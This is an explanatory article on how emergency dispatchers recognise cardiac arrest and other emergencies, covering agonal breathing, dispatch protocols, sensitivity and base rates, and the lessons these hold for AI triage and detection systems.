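# Lessons from emergency dispatch for AI systems that assess emergencies

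## What does an emergency dispatcher have to decide?

An emergency dispatcher answers calls to a number such as 911, 999 or 112, finds out what has happened and where, judges how urgently the patient needs help, and tells the caller what to do until help comes. Research papers also call dispatchers call-takers or telecommunicators. The dispatcher cannot see or touch the patient, so they have to rely on what the caller, who is often frightened, can describe over the phone.

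Researchers have studied this judgement most closely for cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood and the person becomes unresponsive and stops breathing normally. Arrests suit research because the ambulance crew soon finds out whether the dispatcher was right. The dispatcher can also act at once by getting the caller to start cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pressing hard and fast on the chest so that some blood keeps reaching the brain.

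### One call from start to finish

The *CPR LifeLinks Implementation Toolkit*, a guide for dispatch centres and ambulance services from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opens with an imagined but typical call. Jennifer, a high-school student, hears a crash and finds her mother on the kitchen floor, not answering. She dials 911, sobbing. The dispatcher, Andy, first confirms the address and phone number, because the ambulance crew needs to know where to go. Laerdal (2024), a company that makes resuscitation training equipment, sets a target of less than 30 seconds for this step.

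Next, Andy needs to know whether the patient is awake and whether she is breathing normally. Jennifer has already said that she can't get her mother to talk, which answers the first question. She can't tell whether the breathing is normal, but says her mother is gasping. Andy hears the gasping faintly in the background and recognises it as agonal breathing, which happens in the first minutes of a cardiac arrest and does not keep a person alive. He sends an ambulance and tells Jennifer that she needs to do chest compressions and that he will help. He coaches her on rate and depth for five minutes, until firefighters take over, and then hangs up.

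Andy has made two decisions, whether to send an ambulance and whether to start telephone CPR, and the second requires more evidence. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* treat a "no" to either question, whether the person is conscious or whether they are breathing normally, as enough to send the highest-priority response immediately, while the questioning continues. This rule carries little risk, because someone who is unconscious for another reason, or awake and struggling for air, probably needs the same ambulance. Telephone CPR, in which a bystander gives compressions under the dispatcher's instructions, requires both answers to be "no".

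The association also sets time limits, which it describes as minimal acceptable performance. The median time should be under 90 seconds to recognition of the arrest and under 150 seconds to the first compression. Dispatch centres have often been slower. In *Telephone-assisted CPR*, Maier, Luger and Baubin (2016) found intervals in the published studies of 60 to 170 seconds to recognition and 140 to 328 seconds to the first compression.

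Once the dispatcher has decided that the caller should give compressions, they keep the instructions simple. Smyth, van Goor and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support*, advise dispatchers to assume that the caller does not know CPR and to teach compressions without rescue breaths. Once compressions have started, the dispatcher asks whether a defibrillator (a device that can shock the heart back into rhythm) is nearby and, where volunteer schemes exist, alerts volunteers who can bring one. Some of the practical advice is still disputed. The US toolkit has dispatchers help callers move a patient from bed to the floor, whereas Smyth and colleagues advise starting on the bed and pressing deeper, because moving the patient takes time and can injure the rescuer.

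Callers seldom say that someone is in cardiac arrest, and according to Smyth and colleagues, the dispatcher is usually the first to recognise it. Their 2025 guidelines rely on the dispatcher even more. In 2021 the European Resuscitation Council emphasised checking for abnormal breathing before calling, but it now advises people to call for anyone who is unresponsive and to check the breathing while they wait for an answer. Resuscitation Council UK's *Adult basic life support guidelines* also advise calling as early as possible. More callers will therefore reach the dispatcher before they know whether the person is breathing normally.

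### Why minutes matter

Most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die. The US Cardiac Arrest Registry to Enhance Survival (CARES, 2026) recorded 140,427 people whom ambulance crews and other responders tried to resuscitate in 2025 after arrests not caused by injury. Of these, 10.5% left hospital alive, and 8.3% did so with good or moderate brain function. In 71.4% of cases the arrest happened at home, where the only available help is often a relative with a phone.

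According to CARES, a patient in cardiac arrest loses 7–10% of their chance of survival each minute without CPR or a defibrillator. This figure goes back to an early-1990s model by Larsen and colleagues. In 2025, the median time from call to arrival was 7.6 minutes for ambulances and 6.4 minutes for first responders such as fire crews. At Larsen's rate, roughly half of the starting chance is gone before the ambulance arrives, not counting any time that passed before the call.

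Chest compressions slow the loss. The American Heart Association's *CPR within 10 minutes of cardiac arrest may improve survival* (2024) describes an analysis by O'Keefe and colleagues of 198,869 witnessed arrests from the same registry between 2013 and 2022. People who received bystander CPR within two minutes had an 81% greater chance of leaving hospital alive than people who received none. For those who waited up to ten minutes, the advantage was 19%. A dispatcher who takes three minutes to recognise an arrest still helps, but the delay loses most of the benefit.

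In the 2025 CARES registry data, 12.8% of patients with bystander CPR survived, against 7.7% of those without, but CARES did not adjust these figures. Part of the gap reflects whether a bystander saw the collapse. Survival was 16.1% when one did and 4.3% when nobody did, and bystanders started CPR in 50.6% of the arrests they witnessed but only 36.0% of unwitnessed ones. The evidence for telephone CPR has a similar weakness. Smyth and colleagues cite odds of survival 1.67 times as high with a dispatcher's CPR instructions as without, but this is an association, and places that run telephone CPR well may do other things well too.

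Speed matters more in some cardiac arrests than in others. In the CARES data, survival dropped markedly with a slower ambulance when a bystander had seen the collapse and the heart was in a rhythm that a defibrillator can correct. About a third of those patients survive. For unwitnessed arrests, the ambulance's response time made little difference, presumably because many of these patients had already been down too long. The seconds a dispatcher saves therefore help most in the first minutes after a witnessed collapse, when agonal breathing is also most common.

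### Two families of dispatch protocol

Dispatchers usually follow a dispatch protocol, a set of questions and rules for choosing a response based on the answers. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies and sorted most of the protocols in them into two groups.

In the Medical Priority Dispatch System, the dispatcher reads out scripted questions, and the answers lead to a code that determines the response. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (Perera, Riou and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in Western Australia, where one ambulance service covers the whole state. The service's 85 call-takers received 110,401 calls in the first half of 2021. They need no clinical qualification, but they take a first-aid course, a certificate in using the system and in-house training. They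 first ask for the address and phone number, then whether the patient is awake and whether the patient is breathing. If the patient is unconscious, the call-taker should treat listed phrases such as "barely breathing", "fighting for air" and "making funny noises", or any reasonable equivalent, as indicating a cardiac arrest. The same applies if there is uncertainty about the breathing.

Criteria-based dispatch, used in Denmark and Sweden, leaves more to the dispatcher's judgement. The dispatcher has prompts instead of a script, draws out the caller's own account of the symptoms, and matches it to criteria for each level of response. Dispatchers in the two countries had similar probabilities of recognising a cardiac arrest, although all the Danish dispatchers in the research had a medical professional background and 53% of the Swedish dispatchers did not.

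The two families of protocol hardly differ for the first half-minute or so. Dispatchers in both first establish whether the patient is conscious and then whether they are breathing, because the working definition of cardiac arrest is a person who is unresponsive and not breathing normally. Hardeland and colleagues compared the scripted system in Richmond, Virginia, with criteria-based dispatch in Oslo and found similar recognition of cardiac arrest. In both cities, the most common reason for a missed arrest was that someone had misread agonal breathing. The comparison cannot settle which family is better, because it covered only 240 arrests and the cities differ in many other ways. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found no randomised trial comparing one type of protocol with another. Research on changes to the questions suggests that the wording and handling of the breathing question matter more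 than the choice of family.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Comparing dispatchers with each other, or with software, requires a few measures that are easy to confuse. We can distinguish them using an invented example in which a dispatch centre handles 10,000 calls, of which 100 concern a cardiac arrest.

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher treats it as an arrest | 80 | 198 | 278 |
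| Dispatcher does not | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all calls that are real arrests, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of real arrests that the dispatchers recognise, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of other calls that they correctly treat as something else, 9,702 of 9,900, or 98%. Positive predictive value is the share of calls treated as arrests that really were arrests, 80 of 278, or 29%.

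Triage means sorting cases by how urgently they need help. Under-triage is treating a case as less urgent than it is, as with the 20 missed arrests, and over-triage is treating it as more urgent, as with the 198 false alarms. Both terms apply to any emergency, so a dispatcher who puts a stroke in the slow queue is under-triaging too. Some of those 198 people will be unconscious for another serious reason and need the ambulance anyway, so the over-triage in the table looks worse than it is.

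Even with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, seven alarms in ten are false because the base rate of arrests is low. If arrests were ten times rarer and the dispatchers equally skilled, they would catch 8 of 10 arrests but raise about 200 false alarms, and the positive predictive value would fall to 4%. Overall accuracy, the share of all calls judged correctly, doesn't reveal this problem, because at the original base rate a dispatcher who never recognised an arrest would still score 99%.

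The invented centre's figures are close to real ones from Denmark. Researchers examined 108,607 emergency calls made there in 2014, of which 918, or about one in 118, were cardiac arrests. The dispatchers' sensitivity was 72.5%, their specificity 98.8% and their positive predictive value 33.0%. An international review of 47 studies, which Smyth and colleagues cite, found sensitivities from 46% to 98% and specificities from 32% to 100%.

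Some of that spread comes from what researchers count. Perera and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 85.3% in Western Australia, where crews confirmed 320 arrests among 375 calls that call-takers had coded as arrests. This is more than twice the Danish figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Australian study left out callers who were not with the patient, arrests with an evident cause such as hanging, and patients whom the caller described as awake. Its sample also contained no missed arrests, so it can't be used to calculate sensitivity, the share of arrests that dispatchers recognise. More often, studies report only sensitivity, as did 20 of the 26 studies of protocols in the review by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues. A centre that treated every call as an arrest would get a perfect score on that measure. The American Heart Association sets a goal of 75% for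 sensitivity, but its performance measures include no limit on false alarms.

The lopsidedness exists because the two errors do unequal harm. A missed arrest usually means death, while a false alarm may mean chest compressions on someone who did not need them. Maier and colleagues cite a study of 313 such patients in which 2% had fractures and none had reported organ injuries. *Part 7* (2025), the adult basic life support chapter of the American Heart Association's guidelines, accordingly has lay rescuers assume an arrest whenever an adult is unresponsive with absent or abnormal breathing. This rule sets a low threshold, where the threshold is the estimated probability above which a person or system raises the alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more arrests but produces more false alarms, and no threshold avoids both errors as long as the evidence is ambiguous.

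### Software with the same decision to make

Several kinds of AI system now have to set such a threshold. Call-listening software alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. Health chatbots advise people whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or wait. Hospital warning models scan records and vital signs for patients about to deteriorate. Wearables, smart speakers and cameras may detect a collapse when nobody is there to call, and Smyth and colleagues note that a smartwatch that can detect the loss of a pulse is already on sale. All of these systems work from indirect evidence, such as a caller's words, a typed message or a pulse signal from the wrist. The emergencies they look for are rare among the cases they assess, there is little time to gather more information, and a miss does far more harm than a single false alarm. When the evidence is unclear, a chatbot can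 ask another question, as a dispatcher would, but a camera system has only the picture to work from.

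## Which cues make callers and dispatchers miss a cardiac arrest?

In the typical study, dispatchers miss between a fifth and a quarter of cardiac arrests. The most common reason is that the patient still seems to be breathing. Dispatchers also miss arrests when the patient makes seizure-like movements, when the caller gives a wrong diagnosis or is not with the patient, and when the dispatcher never asks the question that would have revealed the arrest.

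### How often dispatchers recognise an arrest

Two systematic reviews collected the published recognition rates. *Recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency calls* (Viereck, Møller and colleagues, 2017) included 16 studies covering 6,955 patients and found a median sensitivity of 73.9%, with a range of 14.1% to 96.9%. *Diagnosis of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest by emergency medical dispatch* (Drennan, Geri and colleagues, 2020) is the 47-study review that Smyth and colleagues cite. It found a median of 79%, with a range of 46% to 98%. The higher median doesn't show that dispatchers improved, because the second review covered a different and larger set of studies, some from the 1990s.

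Both teams thought the studies were too different to average. One problem is that researchers disagree about what counts as recognising an arrest. Of the 16 studies in the earlier review, six went only by the code the dispatcher entered, three looked for particular words in the recording, one counted an arrest as recognised if the dispatcher had sent two ambulances, and three gave no definition. Some studies in the later review used the offer of telephone CPR as a stand-in for recognition. If a dispatcher suspects an arrest and sends the fastest ambulance, but the caller hangs up before getting any instructions, some of these studies would count the call as a success and others as a miss.

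Studies also differ in which arrests they count. Some excluded arrests that nobody saw, patients whose heart rhythm a defibrillator could not correct, or calls from people who were not at the scene. Viereck and colleagues calculated that the studies analysed between 6.1 and 129.3 arrests per 100,000 inhabitants per year. Differences in population health are unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap, so some studies must have examined a small, selected part of the arrests in their area.

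The extreme results come from small studies. The 14.1% comes from 142 arrests handled by an Italian service whose dispatchers had no protocol for such decisions, and the 96.9% comes from 199 arrests in Taiwan. In the later review, the middle half of the studies fell between 69% and 83%, which is a better guide to ordinary performance than the full range. Part of the remaining spread probably reflects real differences in performance, since dispatchers differ in training and in how closely they follow their protocols.

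False alarms are harder to compare, because only 12 studies in the later review reported specificity. Some included all emergency calls without an arrest, even those about broken wrists, while others included only unresponsive patients. Drennan and colleagues found markedly lower specificity in the studies limited to patients who could have been in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers rarely mistake a broken wrist for an arrest, but a faint or an overdose can sound much like one over the phone.

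### Why agonal breathing misleads people

After the heart stops, the brainstem can keep driving breathing for a short time, causing irregular, often deep gasps called agonal breathing. A 2024 review by Juul Grabmayr and colleagues for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation (ILCOR) found agonal breathing in 30% to 60% of arrests. The true share may be higher, because researchers usually work from call recordings and can count only the cases that callers described (Vaillancourt, Jensen and colleagues, 2009, *A survey of factors associated with the successful recognition of agonal breathing*).

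Ambulance crews see agonal breathing much less often. Taniguchi, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Association between agonal breathing and outcomes after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, analysed 9,909 patients in and around Tokyo. Crews typically arrived seven minutes after the call and recorded agonal breathing in about 8.5% of patients. The figure is rough because more than a quarter of the records lacked this information and the researchers had to estimate it. Still, it suggests that crews, who are trained to recognise agonal breathing by sight, often arrive after it has stopped.

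Callers describe abnormal breathing in many ways. *Description of Abnormal Breathing Is Associated With Improved Outcomes* (Fukushima, Panczyk and colleagues, 2017) covers recorded calls for 2,411 cardiac arrests in Arizona. In 459 of them, or 19%, the caller described abnormal breathing. About a third of these callers said "gasping", a fifth said "snoring" or "snorting", and a sixth said "gurgling". Others described moaning, or heavy or noisy breathing. Several of these words suggest sleep, drunkenness or a chest illness more readily than cardiac arrest.

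People ordinarily take breathing as proof that someone is alive, and a patient with agonal breathing moves and makes a noise. In *All sorts of colours of emotions* (2025), Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues interviewed 30 dispatchers from seven UK ambulance services. One described callers who say the patient is breathing while the dispatcher hears agonal breaths in the background. Another, with a year's experience, said new dispatchers are easily persuaded that the patient is breathing and then spend a long time without making progress. Even when the dispatcher is sure the patient is in cardiac arrest, a caller who thinks the patient is alive may not want to give chest compressions. In some of the studies Vaillancourt and colleagues cite, mistaking agonal breathing for a sign of life accounted for up to half of all missed arrests.

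These patients are also more likely to survive. In Arizona, 19.6% of the patients whose callers described abnormal breathing left hospital alive, compared with 8.8% of the others. Much of the difference arises because someone saw 49% of them collapse, against 28% of the others, and 42% had a rhythm that a defibrillator can correct, against 19%. After adjusting for such factors, Fukushima and colleagues still found that their odds of survival were 1.63 times as high. In the Japanese data, 1.8% of patients without agonal breathing had good brain function or only moderate disability after thirty days, compared with 13.0% when either the ambulance crew or the hospital had observed agonal breathing and 19.4% when both had. Gasping indicates that the brainstem is still working, which is more likely when the arrest is recent, but it doesn't itself improve survival.

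Dispatchers nevertheless did worse with these patients. In the Arizona calls where bystanders had not already started CPR, dispatchers recognised 79.7% of arrests when the caller described abnormal breathing and 93.0% when the caller said the patient was not breathing. When the caller described abnormal breathing, recognition took 118.5 seconds rather than 73.5, and the first compression came about 45 seconds later. These percentages imply that calls describing abnormal breathing made up about 21% of the total but 43% of the misses.

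Juul Grabmayr and colleagues report that dispatchers recognise an arrest more readily when the caller describes the patient as dead, but that these patients are less likely to survive and bystanders more often refuse to attempt CPR. They also cite a US study in which dispatchers were less likely to recognise witnessed arrests. The arrests that are easiest to recognise therefore tend to be those where recognition helps least. Sensitivity gives every arrest equal weight, so a dispatch centre can score well on it and still miss a disproportionate share of the people it could have saved.

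### What a caller's answer is worth

Perera and colleagues also measured how often patients described in particular ways were really in arrest. They listened to the opening questions of their 375 calls coded as cardiac arrest, without knowing which patients had been in arrest, and sorted what callers said into 23 categories. The table shows the more common categories and a few that protocols treat as warning signs. One call can count in several rows.

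| What the caller said about the patient | Calls | Confirmed arrests | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead, or "gone" | 92 | 90 | 98% |
| Not breathing | 265 | 230 | 87% |
| Blue or purple | 23 | 19 | 83% |
| Unsure about the breathing | 56 | 43 | 77% |
| Shallow breathing | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Yes, breathing | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| Gasping | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Barely breathing | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Laboured breathing | 9 | 5 | 56% |

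The order of the lower rows means little. "Gasping" had only 11 calls, so its true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 31% and 89%. Every description was more likely than not to mean an arrest, except for a category of two calls in which the caller told the dispatcher to listen to the patient.

When callers were unsure whether the patient was breathing normally, 43 of the 56 patients were in cardiac arrest. Normal breathing in someone lying still is usually visible, so if a caller has looked and can't tell, that is some evidence that it is absent. A dispatcher could easily mistake the answer for missing information and keep asking.

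A "yes" answer was also unreliable. In 15 of the 32 calls, the same caller said at another point that the patient was not breathing, and in 11 the caller added another description. Under the Western Australian script, callers are asked only whether the patient is breathing, and they answered "barely" or "sort of" because neither yes nor no fitted what they saw.

These percentages do not apply to all emergency calls, because the sample leaves out arrests that dispatchers missed and unconscious patients they correctly judged to be breathing normally. If a caller said "yes" and the dispatcher coded an arrest anyway, something else in the call had probably made the dispatcher suspicious.

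In an invented example, 300 callers say an unconscious patient is breathing, but 40 of these patients are in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers suspect an arrest in 32 of the calls because of a further remark, and they are right about 22 of them, as in Western Australia. The other 268 calls include 18 missed arrests. The share of calls with an arrest is therefore 69% among those that dispatchers suspected, 7% among the rest, and 13% overall. Developers who built the 69% into an AI system would greatly overestimate the risk of arrest when a caller says only that the patient is breathing.

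*Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* (Watkins, Jones and colleagues, 2021) included missed arrests. It examined 184 patients taken to one English hospital, 72.8% of whom had received the correct dispatch. Compared with other calls, the odds of recognition were about 0.3 times as high when the caller said that the patient was breathing, and nearly four times as high when the caller said "not breathing". The sample leaves out patients whom crews did not take to hospital.

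Callers' descriptions of consciousness can also mislead dispatchers, although researchers have studied this cue less. In the English calls, a reduced or fluctuating level of consciousness lowered the odds of recognition by about three-quarters. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021), a review of 32 studies, cites US research in which callers gave contradictory information about consciousness in 54% of the unrecognised arrests. A caller may mistake a moan or a twitch for a response and tell the dispatcher that the patient is coming round.

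### Seizures, wrong diagnoses and questions not asked

When blood stops reaching the brain, the patient may briefly jerk or stiffen, which looks like an epileptic seizure. Callers describe such movements in 4% to 12% of cardiac arrests, according to Juul Grabmayr and colleagues. As with agonal breathing, these arrests are harder for dispatchers to recognise, but the patients are more likely to survive. Only about 2% of calls that describe a seizure are cardiac arrests, so a dispatcher who assumes epilepsy is rarely given a reason to doubt that assumption. Dispatchers can avoid the mistake by checking consciousness and breathing, but Kirby and colleagues found that they ask about these late when a caller reports a seizure.

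A wrong diagnosis from the caller has a similar effect. If the caller says "I think he's having a stroke" or "she's diabetic", the dispatcher may ask about that condition when they should be asking about breathing. Both reviews report slower recognition of cardiac arrest when the caller names the wrong condition, and when the dispatcher follows up the caller's theory before checking consciousness and breathing.

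*Telephone-CPR and Recognizing Out-Of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2018), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, sorted 449 arrest calls by how the opening complaint described the patient's breathing and found no statistically significant difference in how long dispatchers took to recognize the arrest. The Arizona researchers, who found a 45-second delay, counted abnormal breathing mentioned at any point in the call, which may explain why the results differ. A vague opening may do little harm if the dispatcher goes on to ask about breathing and gets a clear answer.

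Some callers are not with the patient. A daughter may ring from another city after her father stopped talking on the phone, or a receptionist may call about someone two floors up. These callers can't check the patient's breathing, which delays or prevents recognition, though we don't know by how much. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues found no study devoted to such calls, and 16 of the studies published between 2014 and 2024 excluded them. Recognition rates from those studies therefore describe an easier task than the one dispatchers face. Even a caller in the same building may have to put the phone down and walk to another room. In *Dispatcher-assisted telephone CPR*, an early evaluation of a metropolitan programme, the caller's distance from the patient was a cause of delay in 29% of cases.

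Most callers are calm enough to cooperate, and the evidence on how distress affects recognition is mixed. In a Taiwanese study that Kirby and colleagues cite, dispatchers recognised arrests most often when callers were most distressed, perhaps because screaming is itself a sign that something is badly wrong. A French study found that calm callers gave dispatchers false reassurance. In other studies, however, distress slowed recognition. Distress can also hinder CPR. The most distressed callers in the Taiwanese study, about 8% of the total, were less likely to start it. The UK dispatchers whom Farquharson and colleagues interviewed named strong emotion as one of the main obstacles to starting CPR, and said they sometimes struggled even to get an address.

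Dispatchers also leave out questions or ask the wrong ones. In the early metropolitan programme, unnecessary questions, usually about the patient's age, were the most common cause of delay (57%). Dispatchers ask less when the caller is a doctor or nurse, apparently because they assume that a professional has already assessed the patient. In a Finnish study described in the data tables for ILCOR's review (2024), dispatchers gave CPR instructions to 2% of health professionals and 40% of relatives, though many of the professionals may not have needed them. Reviewers disagree about what this study found. Kirby and colleagues cite it as evidence that dispatchers recognise fewer arrests when a professional calls, while Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite it as evidence that they recognise just as many.

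In some places, though, omitted questions can't explain most misses. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* covers 936 arrests, of which dispatchers recognised 79%. In a group of 115 missed arrests, 95% of the calls covered the patient's breathing and 92% covered consciousness, compared with 98% and 90% for recognised arrests. The dispatchers had usually covered the right subjects but still reached the wrong conclusion, so an audit that only checked whether each question came up would have found little wrong with the missed calls.

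### Four kinds of error

The causes above lead to four kinds of error. In an error of perception, the caller misreads what is in front of them, for example by mistaking gasps for breathing. In an error of description, the caller leaves out or distorts what they noticed. In an error of questioning, the dispatcher doesn't ask for the missing fact, or asks in a way that obscures it. In an error of inference, the dispatcher has the necessary facts but draws the wrong conclusion.

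All four can happen in one short call. For example, Ruth's husband might stiffen on the sofa, jerk for a few seconds and go limp, then gasp about once every ten seconds. Ruth hears the gasps and believes he is breathing, which is an error of perception. She has also noticed the long gaps and his grey face, but she tells the dispatcher only that he has had a fit and is breathing now. This is an error of description, because she leaves out the details that would have alerted the dispatcher.

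The dispatcher asks whether Ruth's husband has epilepsy, how long the fit lasted and how old he is. He makes an error of questioning by not asking whether the breathing is normal. Ruth then volunteers that she can't wake her husband and that he is making a strange snoring noise. He is therefore unresponsive and breathing abnormally, which is enough for the dispatcher to start telephone CPR. But the dispatcher makes an error of inference. People are often drowsy and breathe noisily after a seizure, so he concludes that the patient is recovering and tells Ruth to roll him onto his side.

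Each error in this call made the next more likely, though nobody was careless. Any of them could have been corrected later. For example, Ruth mistakenly believed her husband was breathing normally, but this would have done little harm if the dispatcher had asked her to describe each breath as it came.

Recordings make it hard to tell how common each kind of error is, because a researcher who hears "he's breathing" can't know whether the caller misjudged the gasps or noticed something odd and didn't mention it. Video can help. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues describe Danish research in which ten dispatchers watched security-camera footage of cardiac arrests and found that it differed considerably from the scene they had pictured. This shows that a lot of information doesn't reach the dispatcher, but not whether callers missed it or just didn't mention it.

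Errors of inference are easier to detect. In the English study, callers described the patient as unconscious with absent, ineffective or noisy breathing in 79.8% of the 184 arrests, but only 72.8% of all the patients received the correct dispatch. At least 7%, about 13 patients, therefore got the wrong dispatch even though the caller had supplied the key facts. The true number may be higher, because dispatchers may have recognised some of the other arrests from different clues.

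The kind of error also determines what software could do about it. A program that analyses the call might connect "can't wake him" with "snoring", or detect that nobody has asked whether the breathing is normal. It can't detect a grey face that the caller never mentioned, and it can correct the caller's judgement of the breathing only if the phone picks up the gasps. A chatbot that receives typed messages has no audio of the breathing.

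## Which other emergencies are misjudged, and in which direction?

Dispatchers tend to over-triage calls that mention a well-known warning sign and under-triage emergencies that lack one. They send a fast ambulance for chest pain, slurred speech or a car crash, though the patient usually turns out not to need it. A heart attack without chest pain, or a brain bleed after a minor fall, may get a slower response. A dispatch centre can therefore send far too many ambulances for a condition and still miss many of the people who have it.

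### Stroke

When a stroke is caused by a blocked blood vessel in the brain, doctors can dissolve the clot with drugs or pull it out, but both treatments work best early. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,164 stroke patients around Bergen, Norway, from 2018 and 2019. The dispatch centre was the first to assess 831 of them. Of these, 81% had called within 24 hours and received an ambulance with lights and sirens. The other 19% had called later or received a slower response, so that figure combines dispatchers' errors with patients' delays. Trouble speaking was the only symptom clearly associated with being in the 81% group.

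The share of strokes that dispatchers recognise depends on how researchers count. Iversen and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found a sensitivity of 63.4% when they counted only the dispatcher's code and 76.8% when they also counted other signs that the dispatcher suspected a stroke. *Telephone triage and dispatch of ambulances to patients* (Jamtli, Hov and colleagues, 2024) compared six months of dispatch codes in Oslo with hospital diagnoses and found a sensitivity of 77%, close to the typical figure for cardiac arrest. But only 201 of the 1,238 people who got an ambulance for a suspected stroke actually had a stroke, a positive predictive value of 16%. *Evaluating stroke recognition and time metrics in Emergency Dispatch* (Leto, Farbu and colleagues) found a positive predictive value of 14% in Western Norway. No single condition explains the false alarms, since the patients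 without a stroke whom the Oslo stroke centre admitted had 145 different diagnoses.

Oslo dispatchers coded 87% of the strokes they recognised as a lopsided face, a weak limb or sudden trouble speaking. Of the 60 strokes they missed, they coded 43% as an "unclear problem", 28% as reduced consciousness and 10% as an injury. The missed patients reached hospital 11 minutes later than the recognised ones. Dispatchers also spent less time on the missed patients' calls before sending an ambulance, a median of 55 seconds compared with 89. Jamtli and colleagues suspect that workload and response-time targets discouraged further questions. Ambulance crews later suspected a stroke in about two-thirds of the missed patients, so a trained person at the scene could often see the signs.

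Callers are less reliable observers. Smaadal, Iversen and Brattebø (2026), in *Investigation of symptoms in emergency medical calls*, listened to 67 calls about stroke patients who later had a clot removed. Callers mentioned trouble speaking in 79% of the calls but a drooping face in only 43%, although hospital doctors found one in 96% of the patients. In some patients, the droop may have worsened on the way to hospital. In 36% of the calls, the patient had fallen or was lying on the floor, which could make a dispatcher suspect an injury. Dispatchers asked about face, arms and speech together in only two of the 67 calls.

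Iversen and colleagues also built an AI model to help with these cases. It estimates the probability of stroke by combining separate analyses of the call transcript and of the patient's hospital records and prescriptions. In tests on 2,980 calls it had a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 79.6%. Its positive predictive value was 54%, but strokes made up 23% of the test calls. The Bergen centre receives about 56,000 medical calls a year, and judging by the 831 patients over two years, fewer than 1% of those calls concern a stroke. With the same sensitivity and specificity at that base rate, the model would flag about one call in five, and only about 3% of the flagged calls would be strokes. The researchers had not yet tuned the threshold, so a later version may trade sensitivity against specificity differently.

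The model showed one possible advantage over a dispatcher who has only the call. Among 14 strokes that dispatchers had missed, it detected six from the transcript alone and nine when it also had the patients' records, which can show an earlier stroke or a relevant drug that the caller never mentioned. The records did not help with false alarms, as the model cleared nine of 41 patients whom dispatchers had wrongly suspected of having a stroke, whether or not it had their records. These groups are too small for a reliable estimate, and the researchers did not compare the model with dispatchers across all the calls, so we don't know whether it would improve on current practice.

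### Major injury

How an accident happened often misleads dispatchers about how badly someone is injured. In *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, Nilsbakken, Wisborg and colleagues (2025) studied 3,633 patients from the national trauma registry whose calls went to the Oslo centre. They measured severity with the New Injury Severity Score, which hospital staff calculate from the patient's worst injuries, and counted scores above 15 as severe and below 9 as minor. Dispatchers gave too low a priority to 15% of the severely injured patients and the highest priority to 89% of those with minor injuries.

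Half of the under-triaged patients had fallen from a low height, and slightly more than half were over 66. Among severely injured patients, the odds of a low priority were 7.4 times as high after a low-energy fall as after a traffic accident, after adjusting for age and severity. They were 5.4 times as high if the patient was fully or almost fully alert, and 1.8 times as high for women as for men. Traffic accidents accounted for half of the over-triaged cases. Dispatchers seem to give more weight to the force of the accident than to the frailty of the patient, but an older person can be badly hurt by a fall that would not seriously hurt a younger one.

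The 89% is too high to describe injury calls in general. Patients with minor injuries entered the registry if a hospital had called out its trauma team for them or if they had certain penetrating wounds, such as a stab to the torso, so most had probably looked seriously hurt to someone. The 89% is also the share of minor injuries that got the highest priority. Over-triage made up 62% of the high-priority dispatches.

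### Heart attack

In a heart attack, a blocked artery starves part of the heart muscle of blood. The heart usually keeps beating and the patient is awake, unlike in cardiac arrest, which a heart attack can cause. *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration* (Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues, 2022) examined 5,418 calls in Copenhagen about patients whom a hospital diagnosed with a heart attack within 24 hours. An emergency ambulance went to 90% of patients whose recorded symptom was chest pain and to 40% of the others. Patients without recorded chest pain made up 24% of all patients but 65% of those who got no emergency ambulance.

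Some of that gap arises because the data include a non-emergency helpline, which patients without chest pain were more likely to have rung. When Møller and colleagues modelled sending an emergency ambulance to every patient without chest pain, they found no improvement in survival. They did predict a benefit from giving more of these patients aspirin on the way to hospital. Crews had given aspirin to 37% of eligible patients without chest pain, compared with 73% of those with it, so patients whose symptoms don't suggest a heart attack can also miss out on treatment after the ambulance arrives.

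Chest pain leads mostly to over-triage. In North Denmark, according to *More emergency patients presenting with chest pain*, it accounted for almost a quarter of the most urgent ambulance dispatches, but only about one in ten patients with chest pain had a heart attack. Some of the others had different serious conditions, but nearly half went home with a non-specific diagnosis.

### Sepsis

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It has no single sign that the public knows to report. In *Effect of prehospital transportation on 24-h fluid volume*, breathlessness was the main symptom in 38% of sepsis patients who came by ambulance, and fever in only 11%. Fever is often present without being the main symptom. *Keywords reflecting sepsis presentation based on mode of emergency department arrival* found a known or suspected abnormal temperature in two-thirds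 of 479 patients.

In the first of these studies, only 39% of the sepsis patients who came by ambulance had a top-priority one. The largest set of figures comes from telephone triage for out-of-hours family doctors in the Netherlands, not from ambulance dispatch. *Predicting sepsis-related mortality and ICU admissions from telephone triage information* (Loots, Smits and colleagues, 2023) analysed 155,486 contacts with possible infections. In 1,363 of them, the patient entered intensive care within a week or died of the infection within 30 days. Triage nurses had put about 41% of these patients in the three least urgent of six categories, compared with 63% of all patients. The 41% probably overstates the nurses' errors, because some patients will have become seriously ill only after the call and the study left out patients the nurses sent straight to hospital by ambulance.

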